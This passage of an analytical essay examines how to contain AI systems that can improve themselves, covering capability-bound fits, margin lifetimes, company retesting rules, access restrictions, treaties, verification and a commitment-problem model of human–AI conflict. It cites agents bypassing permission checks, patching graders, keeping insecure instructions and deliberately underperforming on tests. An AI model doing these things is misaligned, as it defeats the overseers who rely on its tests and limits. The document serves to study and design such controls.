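Here σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for DPO, y₀ is the lowest level, H is the height of the rise, and b and k set its position and steepness. The fit penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for being below a data point as for being above it by the same amount, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

| Benchmark | Attainable score with 10²⁴ operations | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
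|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Less reliably |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge exams) | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| MATH, level 5 (hard competition problems) | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

To find out whether a boundary lasts, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, too many new models exceeded the boundary.

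Base models already came close to the boundary on knowledge tests, but fell well short of it on mathematics and instruction-following. Testing a base model therefore predicts its later knowledge better than its later reasoning.

For ordinary models, this boundary is much better than a margin chosen by judgement. It is less reliable for a system that trains itself, because it describes what developers have achieved with the methods they had at the time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that a new kind of training could raise the boundary without more computing power. Their method would detect this only after new models had exceeded the old boundary. Mathematics, where the boundary moved most, is also one of the areas where models can most easily train on their own work.

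Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that pretraining budgets are becoming a weaker guide in general. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. Laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms and thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A fixed compute threshold relies on algorithmic efficiency staying the same, which is what an AI system that improves algorithms would change.

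### How long a margin lasts

If no method gives a reliable maximum, an evaluator can instead estimate how long the system will take to reach a given limit. Suppose an arrangement depends on the system scoring below that limit, and its measured score is m points below it. The first round of self-improvement adds r points, and each later gain is (1 + a) times the one before. If a is 0.2, for example, each gain is 20% larger than the last.

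After n rounds, the total gain is

r + r(1 + a) + … + r(1 + a)ⁿ⁻¹ = r · [(1 + a)ⁿ − 1] / a

The system reaches the limit when this equals m. Rearranging gives

(1 + a)ⁿ = 1 + am/r

and taking logarithms gives the number of rounds:

n = ln(1 + am/r) / ln(1 + a)

If the gains stay constant, a is zero and the answer is m/r. If the gains shrink, a is negative and their total never exceeds r/|a|. If that bound is no larger than the margin, the system never reaches the limit.

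The table assumes that the first round adds 0.1.

| Change in the gain each round | Rounds to use up a margin of 1 | Rounds to use up a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 20% | Never | Never |
| Shrinks 5% | 13.5 | Never |
| Stays constant | 10 | 20 |
| Grows 10% | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Grows 20% | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Grows 50% | 4.4 | 5.9 |

If every round of self-training produces the same gain, doubling the margin doubles the number of rounds needed to cross it. If each gain is 20% larger than the last, doubling the margin adds fewer than three rounds. A large margin therefore helps least when gains keep growing, which is the case that most worries evaluators.

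To turn rounds into time, let the first round take t weeks and each later round take c times as long as the one before. If c is less than 1, the validity period is

T = t · (1 − cⁿ) / (1 − c)

Suppose the first round takes a week. If the gains and the length of each round stay constant, a margin of 1 lasts ten weeks. If each round takes 10% less time than the last, the margin lasts 6.5 weeks. If the gains also grow by 20% a round, it lasts about 4.7 weeks.

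The weak point is the value of a, which evaluators have to estimate from noisy scores. Suppose the first two gains are both 0.10, but evaluators mismeasure the second by 0.01. If they record 0.11, they will conclude that gains are growing by 10% and that the margin will last about seven rounds. If they record 0.09, they will conclude that gains are shrinking by 10% and that the system will never reach the limit. So they should base the validity period on the fastest growth that the data can't rule out, not on their best estimate.

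The formula also assumes that progress is smooth. Larsen and colleagues warn that a cap on loss would let companies keep discovering better methods without using them. If a company later broke the cap or other developers stole the methods, capability could jump. It could also jump if a self-training system spent months writing better training code before anyone gave it the processors to run that code. The first gain would then be far larger than any measured earlier.

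Published rates give a rough idea of how long a margin, such as 7 points on the capability index, can last in practice.

| Rate of progress | Points per year | How long 7 points would last |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with the same loss | 6.9 | About 12 months |
| The best open models | 13.3 | About 6 months |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, August to November 2026 | About 42 | About 2 months |

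The rates for open models come from Ivanov. The last rate comes from the scores Kaplan published for three unreleased models, which rose from 175.8 in August to 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. That rate covers only three months and uses Anthropic's version of the index, so the comparison is approximate. In all three cases, people and AI systems worked together to build new models. Nobody has comparable data for a system improving alone.

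### Void, temporary or out of date

Test results for a system that can train itself are still useful for estimating what it can do in the near future. Training takes time and computing power, and the experiments so far have produced gains over hours or days, many of them small. A system that solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks is therefore unlikely to solve 90% an hour later. But the results don't establish a permanent maximum, because no existing method limits how capable the system's new weights might be.

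A measured limit is useful only if it stays valid long enough for the people relying on it to act. They have to notice that the system has improved, test it again and respond before it reaches the limit. If retesting takes four weeks and responding takes one, a validity period of 4.7 weeks is too short, and the measurement is practically useless. The same measurement would be useful if it stayed valid for six months.

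Treating a measurement as valid for a fixed period has a different weakness, because the rate of improvement can change before the period ends. At the start of 2026, the rate at which OpenAI's loss had fallen since 2022 implied that a further fall of 0.08 would take more than three and a half years. At the rate METR found from February onwards, it takes about six months.

Evaluators could respond by measuring how fast systems improve. Kaplan has suggested a version of this, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR has been trying to do it from outside. Measuring the rate of improvement should give earlier warning than measuring the level of capability, since a system far below a dangerous threshold may be approaching it quickly. PostTrainBench and similar tests of research ability can help because they measure part of what determines how much a system will improve next.

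The rate at which capability improves is harder to measure than its current level. Measuring it requires a scale on which a point represents the same gain at the bottom as at the top, and tests that the newest models don't already pass. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Different scales can also give conflicting results, as loss and ECI did in 2026. Outsiders normally see only released models, and in November Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 6.9 points above its best released one.

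A change in the rate doesn't show what caused it either. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores sped up only once for each company, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's change came in 2024, before AI agents could do much to help with research, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Both could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic might have adopted later. A one-off change raises *r* but leaves *a* near zero, so a margin runs out sooner, but the gains don't keep growing. If AI research assistance caused the change, *a* could be positive.

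The best use of a measured limit is to publish it with an expiry date based on the fastest rate of improvement consistent with the evidence, and to move the date earlier if the rate rises. This requires access to the developer's strongest internal models and retesting soon enough for the results to be useful.

### Thresholds and retesting in company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks already contain both thresholds for self-improvement and rules on when to test again. OpenAI's 2025 framework, mentioned earlier, sets its threshold by how fast models advance. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead describes what a model can do. It counts self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control of a model, and divides the risk of losing control into three tiers. At the second tier, the model is about as good as a human expert at complex, sustained work and can reliably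 avoid detection in various tests. At the third, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can't be reliably monitored.

A threshold based on the speed of progress suits a self-training system better than one based on ability, because it directly tests whether progress has accelerated. But if it can be applied only after several months of faster progress, it detects the acceleration late. An ability threshold can be checked on the day of the test, though the result doesn't by itself show how soon the system will reach the next tier.

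Under its framework, OpenAI updates its published assessment of a model after certain events, including further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a change in how OpenAI uses the model in its own systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the assessment needs updating. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

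Anthropic uses its capability index to look for changes in the rate of progress. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier models, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the line, within the normal range of error. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. A check like this can detect faster progress only after a model that shows it already exists.

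Earlier policies linked retesting more directly to the amount of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher threshold at one that could dramatically accelerate progress. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. One of its thresholds was the ability to speed up AI research considerably, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

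Adjusting for better methods is a sensible way to handle self-improvement, since a system that doubles its training efficiency then counts as having twice the computing power. But someone has to measure the efficiency gain, and a system may make that gain between assessments. The calendar limits are easier to enforce, but they were designed for progress at the speed of human research teams.

If a system improved at the rate of Anthropic's unreleased models in late 2026, a 7-point margin would run out four months before a six-month review. The AIDE² agent overtook its human-designed rival in eight days, and 22 runs of that length would fit between two such reviews. The other triggers in OpenAI's framework could lead to an earlier test, but most depend on someone at the company noticing that the system has changed.

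## Which kinds of access must containment terms forbid?

Retesting helps only if someone learns that a system has changed. Access terms prevent the system from making some changes in the first place. They shrink the reachable set R(w₀, A, B) without changing the score of the tested weights.

Suppose a system could take k separate routes to a better version of itself, and Cᵢ is the best score that route i leads to. If the system can't combine routes, then

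Cmax(w₀, A, B) = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ)

For example, a system might reach 50% on a set of hacking tasks by training itself, 50% by training a separate model and 45% by rewriting its scaffold. If the terms ban only self-training, the system can still reach 50% by training a separate model. If they ban that too, it can still reach 45%.Banning only the most obvious method may therefore not reduce what the system can do.

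The table lists eight kinds of access. The wordings are illustrative, and a real agreement would need definitions and exceptions for each.

| Kind of access | Loop it enables | Possible wording | Useful work lost | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to its own weights | Direct edits, with or without training | No process under the system's control may change the weights that the running model uses | Products that adapt to each user | Fingerprints of the running weights |
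| Gradients and optimizers | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on its own output | The system may not start or configure any process that computes updates to its weights | Automatic tuning and debugging of training runs | Software permissions and job logs |
| Computing power for training | Any loop that needs training runs | The system may use processors only for approved jobs, up to a fixed weekly total | Quick small experiments | Processor records, compared with approved jobs |
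| Adding its outputs to a training set | Self-training, and inheritance by a successor | Nobody may train a model on the system's outputs without approval and a record of their source | Cheap worked solutions in mathematics and programming | Source records and audits of training files |
| Changing the grader | Self-rewarding | The system may not alter or choose the tests that decide whether a change takes effect | Faster writing and repair of tests | Outside custody of the tests |
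| Changing training code | Better training of successors | A person must approve changes to training code before anyone runs it | Large savings in computing power and staff time | Review records, and rebuilding the software from approved code |
| Lasting memory and tools | Scaffold improvement | Saved notes and tools expire unless evaluators test the system with them | Learning from earlier work on long projects | Copies of all stored files, and tests with and without them |
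| Training or instructing another model | Improvement through successors and helpers | The same terms apply to every model that the system trains, edits or directs | Automated research, including safety research | A register of models and their origins, and message logs |

### Weights, optimizers and processors

A clause about weights works best if it forbids any change to the numbers that the running model uses, whatever the method. A clause that covers only gradient descent would miss edits made without an optimizer, and one that protects only the released file would miss In-Cell Learning.

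Researchers who study a model's internals may want an AI system's help, and the system needs only read access to the weights for this work. But if it can also send files elsewhere, it can make a copy that the ban on writing to the weights doesn't cover. Terms that let a system read weights should therefore forbid it from exporting them.

A write ban disrupts little at present, because most systems already run with fixed weights. A ban on optimizers is more disruptive, because an agent that helps with AI research has to start small training runs, if only to test whether code works. The wording in the table mostly avoids this problem by covering only the system's own weights, but it then needs a separate clause on other models.

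Computing power is easier to count than the other items in the table, and a cap on it also slows loops that the terms don't name. In the notation used earlier, a cap lowers B instead of narrowing A. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that block models above a capability threshold. A fixed cap restricts less as training methods become more efficient. It also limits safety research, unless the rules exempt it and someone can tell which research qualifies.

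### Training data, graders and training code

If containment terms restrict only what a system may do, a developer can still save its outputs and train a successor on them a year later. The clause on training data therefore has to bind people as well as the system. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases come close to such a clause. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the guidelines recommend that developers be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that the effects can be undone.

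Deleting a model or file does not necessarily remove what later models have learned from it. Gong and colleagues describe research on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through data it generated, even though the content does not reveal the trait. An inspector who reads the training examples might find nothing wrong, so the records have to show which model wrote each example.

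Source records also can't identify all AI-written text, because people post it on public websites and a developer who collects web pages will pick up some of it unknowingly. A clause can reasonably cover outputs that a developer takes directly from the system, but no company could show that it had complied with a clause covering everything the system had ever written.

It helps to separate proposing a change to the grader from accepting it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of improvement into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them and implementing the accepted ones. The terms could let the system handle the first two stages and reserve the last two for someone else. The system could still find bugs and write fixes, which is much of the useful work.

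The hard case is a broken grader, like the crashing scoring script that AIDE² patched. A strict clause would forbid such a repair, because permission to edit the grader would also let a system weaken a test it was failing. The system could still report the bug and suggest the patch, but it would have to wait for a person to install it.

An independent grader also has to check for permission violations. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and ignores these violations will keep selecting unsafe updates. They suggest building security checks into the selection process, so that a high score can't get a rule-breaking candidate selected.

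Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can revise access controls, data-retention rules, audit procedures or the means of restoring an earlier version, each revision may weaken the protection against the next one. Changing the improvement process can also invalidate earlier checks of it. The ban on changing the grader should therefore also cover permission settings, logs and backup copies. Keeping them all outside the part that the system can update lets people reverse a bad change.

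A company gives up the most by restricting changes to training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic cautions that these figures do not represent real-world gains in training speed, but they show how much of this work a company would give up.

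Human approval of every change would also be hard to sustain. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic now uses Claude to review proposed changes, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But Claude's review is a weak access control, because the author and the reviewer may share blind spots. A more realistic rule would require human approval only for code that determines how models are trained, graded or contained, and leave the rest to automatic review.

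### Memory, tools and other models

Memory and tools can preserve unsafe behavior as well as raise capability. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and applies it to later tasks. If developers then train a model on those later tasks, the model's weights may come to encode the shortcut.

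Pu and colleagues report a similar case, in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave Hyperagents, the system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure, some benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates. A certificate lets a program confirm which website it has reached, but a self-signed one has no independent party vouching for it. The system added a lasting instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Inspecting only the weights would not have revealed the instruction.

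An agent's memory can also undermine the containment terms. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. If the terms depend on approval, the agent should be able to read the record of approval but not write to it.

A total ban on memory would make agents much less useful on projects that last for weeks. A milder term could make saved files expire after a set period, which would limit how much a system can accumulate. Another could require evaluators to test the system with its saved files loaded and approve only that version.

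Which kinds of access to forbid depends on what the containment arrangement counts as part of the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, calls this the system boundary. If designers draw it too tightly, the safety argument leaves out some risks, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. By that standard, memory files and tools belong inside the boundary, since the developer controls them and they affect what the system can do. Public websites belong outside it, but the system's access to them belongs inside.

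The boundary also has to include models that the system trains or directs. Otherwise, whether the limits apply depends on which model does the work. But banning a system from training or directing other models would stop some research that makes AI safer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

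The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, a ban on training any other model would have ruled out work of this kind. A size limit might allow it, since agents can learn a lot from small models that pose little danger themselves. Under that limit, agents could still develop a method that works on larger models, so applying it to a frontier model would need separate approval.

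### Testing the wording

The gaps become clearer if we compare a few possible clauses on the same cases.

| Case | "The system may not train itself" | "The system may not write to its own weights" | "Nobody may make a lasting change to the system or its successor without outside approval" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system edits its weights without an optimizer | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| The system writes examples, and a fixed program trains it on them | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
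| Staff train a successor on the system's saved outputs | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The system saves notes and writes new tools | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The system trains a separate model as a helper | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if helpers count as part of the system |
| The same system gets more tokens and attempts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

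The third wording works best because it describes an effect and applies to everyone. It still needs a definition of "successor" that includes helpers, and a separate limit on tokens and attempts, because more of either raises capability without any lasting change. Its main fault is that it is too broad. Read literally, it would require outside approval whenever an agent saved a note or fixed a typo in the training software.

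Some restrictions can be looser than others. The system should never be able to write to its own weights or change the tests, permissions or logs, because every other safeguard relies on those remaining intact. Training runs and changes to training data or code can go ahead with approval and a test of the result. The system can have standing permission for memory and tools, provided that evaluators include them when they retest.

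### Red lines and draft treaties

International proposals have so far used much shorter wording. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, published a set of red lines after a meeting in Beijing. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities, so a system could not get around it by training a separate model.

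The word "assistance" makes this stricter than a requirement for approval, because it keeps a person involved in the process. If approval were enough, a company could give permission once and then leave a closed loop running for months. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, included a similar example, a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This ban requires only authorisation, and "significantly" leaves room for argument about a long series of small gains.

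Both proposals concern what a system can do. Checking compliance therefore requires testing whether the system can improve itself, and that test has the same weakness as any other capability measurement. A rule about access is easier to apply because an inspector can check permissions without knowing how the system would use them.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that instead sets limits based on the scale of training. Lifland mentions it as a possible basis for an international deal. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³, and have inspectors monitor runs above 10²². It would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence.

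These thresholds suit pretraining better than self-improvement. In PostTrainBench, an agent had one H100 processor for ten hours. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the most it could use was

10¹⁵ × 36,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 1/2,800 of the treaty's limit for later training. Larger models need more computation, but can still stay below the level for monitoring. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below that level. Editing weights without training can take far less. A treaty would therefore need terms on access as well as computation thresholds. The draft's research ban partly covers this gap, but research is harder to monitor than processors.

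### Rules that companies apply to themselves

OpenAI's guidelines aim for something like the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea before deployment, to the training run. Its 2025 framework already took a step in this direction by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

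According to 凤凰网, several senior managers should review the argument for each run, and each should be able to veto it. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for safety in their performance reviews. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the time limits in an earlier version of these rules, from August. Monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must pause the run if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds sandboxing during research and a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from noticing and judging the problem. A run may change the weights many times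 in an hour, so staff also need a copy of the weights saved before the alert.

These rules govern the run as a whole, but they don't by themselves determine how much of it the system may control. A fully approved run might still use data, grades and code that the current model produced. In that case, the reviewers' vetoes are useful only if this is disclosed in the safety argument.

Anthropic has tried to restrict what outsiders can do with its models. Willison reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described measures to make Claude less effective at frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI processors. Users would not have known when the measures applied. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It withdrew the policy after widespread anger from researchers.

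As a containment term, the policy had a gap, because it did not stop Anthropic from using the same models on its own research. The hidden limits would also have interfered with measurement, since an outside tester of Claude's ability to do AI research might have recorded a lower score than Anthropic's staff could get. If a company restricts a model, evaluators need to know about the restriction and have a version without it.

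Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the reverse in a thread that Willison quotes. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. A rival could then use that model to build a better one, so Howard is wrong to argue that the frontier can't advance "by definition". The rule would spread power more evenly, which was Howard's other aim, but it could either speed up or slow down progress. Howard himself does not want to slow self-improvement.

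### Waiting before using a new model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and wants a law to impose a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

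Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic were six generations away from losing the ability to stop its AI, these waits would postpone that point by 84 days, and only if nothing useful happened during them. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems whatever its competitors do.

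Lifland's modelling suggests delays of a similar size. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, calculated on the assumption that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

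Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland uses a forecasting model to estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the actual delay is probably a little longer. Other research continues in the meantime, so the postponement blocks only one route to improvement.

A long enough wait also gives time for testing. In the earlier example, with four weeks for retesting and one for responding, a 14-day wait ends before the results arrive, while a 60-day wait leaves more than three weeks to spare. But the wait doesn't permanently remove any access, so once it ends, the new model can write training code and data for its successor just as the old one did.

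The wording has gaps too. The term applies only to the new model, so older models can carry on with the same research. It also depends on what the research is "aimed at", but safety work can improve capabilities as a side effect. The company would have to keep records of what its staff used the new model for, and of any data they saved from it for later.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development itself. The institute hopes to work with companies on better practices, some of which may later become formal standards, but it does not intend to impose requirements. So for now, companies can drop most of these rules whenever they choose.

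### How to check a ban on self-training

An inspector with access to a system can start by checking whether its weights have changed since the test. Evaluators can record a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day of the test, and the inspector can later compute it again and compare the two. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single weight almost certainly produces a different string.

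The fingerprint has to come from the running weights, not the released file. Fingerprints can also cover the scaffold, saved memory, tests and training code. A mismatch does not prove wrongdoing, because converting the weights to another number format also changes the fingerprint. A match shows only that the tested system is still there, not whether it has trained another model elsewhere.

Inspectors can compare records of what each processor did with the list of approved jobs and look for work that nobody can explain. This is practical for big training runs, which occupy many processors for weeks. Judging by the PostTrainBench figures, small runs are harder to pick out from ordinary use, so inspectors would also need job logs and the right to examine samples of the work.

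Repeat tests can reveal improvement whatever caused it. Their weakness is that small gains need a large number of tasks. Suppose the system originally solved a share p₀ of tasks and now solves p₁. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, each test needs roughly

n = 7.84 · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

different tasks. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 tasks per test, and a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090. Using the same tasks both times can reduce these numbers, but a system with lasting memory may have kept the answers. Evaluators therefore need a stock of private tasks, and a system that deliberately performs badly could still defeat the comparison.

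No single check covers every route, so it is important to have people who can follow up on discrepancies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for legislation, including embedded evaluators. Like the evaluators in Kaplan's proposal, they would work inside the company, and could verify that its safeguards work as the company describes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their main advantage for access terms is that they can ask why a job ran, who approved it and where its outputs went, and compare the answers with the logs.

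### Pausing when competitors might not

All these checks assume that the inspector knows where the system is, but a pause among rival companies or countries also has to deal with undeclared training. Anthropic considers this harder than earlier problems in arms control. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many ordinary uses. The incentive to cheat is also enormous, because a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

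For that reason, Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying compliance, which is harder. An intelligence service might detect signs of a secret training run without being able to prove it. Verification requires each side to convince the others that it has stopped. Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

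By that standard, the existing rules and proposals are incomplete.

| Rule | What triggers it | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Training a model that advances the frontier | The passage of 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first, or longer | A government agency |
| Howard's rule | Having the top-ranked model | Another laboratory taking first place | Whoever compiles the ranking |
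| The Beijing red line | Nothing, since it always applies | Human approval and assistance | Unspecified |

Amodei's proposed law comes closest, but one country's agency can't settle a dispute between countries. "Significantly greater capabilities" also needs a definition that a company can't get around by releasing many small improvements, each below the threshold. One solution would be to compare each new model with the last one that went through the full waiting period, so that small gains add up.

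Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible", partly because some company leaders would never agree to one. The magazine asked Anthropic how a brake on development would work and got no reply. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but such arrangements took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that long. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but that would change which company was in the lead, and the others could keep training.

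## What happens to deterrence and trade when capability can grow?

Deterrence and trade with an AI system, like a pause among rivals, last only while each side prefers keeping the arrangement to breaking it. A threat to shut the system down must still work next year, and a bargain must stay attractive to both sides after one of them has grown stronger. Tests of the current weights mainly show whether these conditions hold today.

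### The commitment problem

Political scientists encountered this problem while trying to explain why wars happen. Fighting destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a peaceful split that both would prefer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which humans and AI systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

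The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes miss such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they find a deal that both prefer but cannot trust each other to keep it because no higher authority will enforce it.

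A side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, even if it is neither hostile nor dishonest. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. The declining side attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. They couldn't have relied on a Russian promise to stay out of the Balkans, because a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push harder there.

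People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate without a court, because anyone who cheats loses future business. Fearon points out that this fails if the side that gets cheated may not survive to retaliate.

### A two-period example

Suppose humans and an AI system divide a resource worth 1 in each of two periods, and the system is growing stronger. If humans fight now, they lose c in the fighting and win both periods' resources with probability p₁, so they can expect 2p₁ − c.

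If they wait, the most the system can give them now is the whole of the first period's resource, which is worth 1. In the second period, it only has to offer what humans could then get by fighting, which is p₂ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p₂ − c. The cost appears on both sides and cancels, so humans fight now if

2p₁ > 1 + p₂

Let p₁ be 0.8.

| Humans' chance of winning later (p₂) | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | What humans do |
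|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 − c | 1.3 − c | Fight |
| 0.6 | 1.6 − c | 1.6 − c | Either |
| 0.7 | 1.6 − c | 1.7 − c | Accept a deal |

The fight in the first row is wasteful. If c is 0.1 for each side, humans can expect 1.5 from the fight and the system can expect 0.3. Both would do better if humans received 1.6 in total and the system received 0.4. But humans can get at most 1 in the first period, so the system would have to give them the other 0.6 in the second period, when an offer of 0.2 would be enough to prevent a fight.

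Rearranging the condition shows that humans wait as long as the decline in their chance of winning, p₁ − p₂, is no more than 1 − p₁. The more likely they are to win now, the harder it is to compensate them for waiting. With an 80% chance of winning today, they can accept a fall of up to 20 percentage points, but with a 95% chance they can accept only 5.

The exact threshold depends on the set-up. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyses a version that continues indefinitely, in which the declining side makes the offers and war destroys a share d of the resources. If both sides care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20% of the resources, the threshold is a fall of 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including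 coups and civil wars. In each case, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

### What a cap on self-improvement could do

In the example, a cap that keeps p₂ at 0.6 or above makes a deal possible. The system may have reason to accept such a cap. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting how much stronger it becomes, because this may save it from attack.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein is less hopeful about bargaining over a right to self-improve, because "any compromise that grants limited self-improvement thereby grants a limited power shift". That is true, but the example shows that a deal is still possible if the shift is small enough. He also recommends capping increases in capability.

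The cap must limit total growth as well as its speed. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the side that receives it a little stronger. As long as no single concession causes a sudden jump in strength, the two sides never fight, but the conceding side's position keeps getting worse. Slow self-improvement could likewise avoid a conflict and still leave humans with very little.

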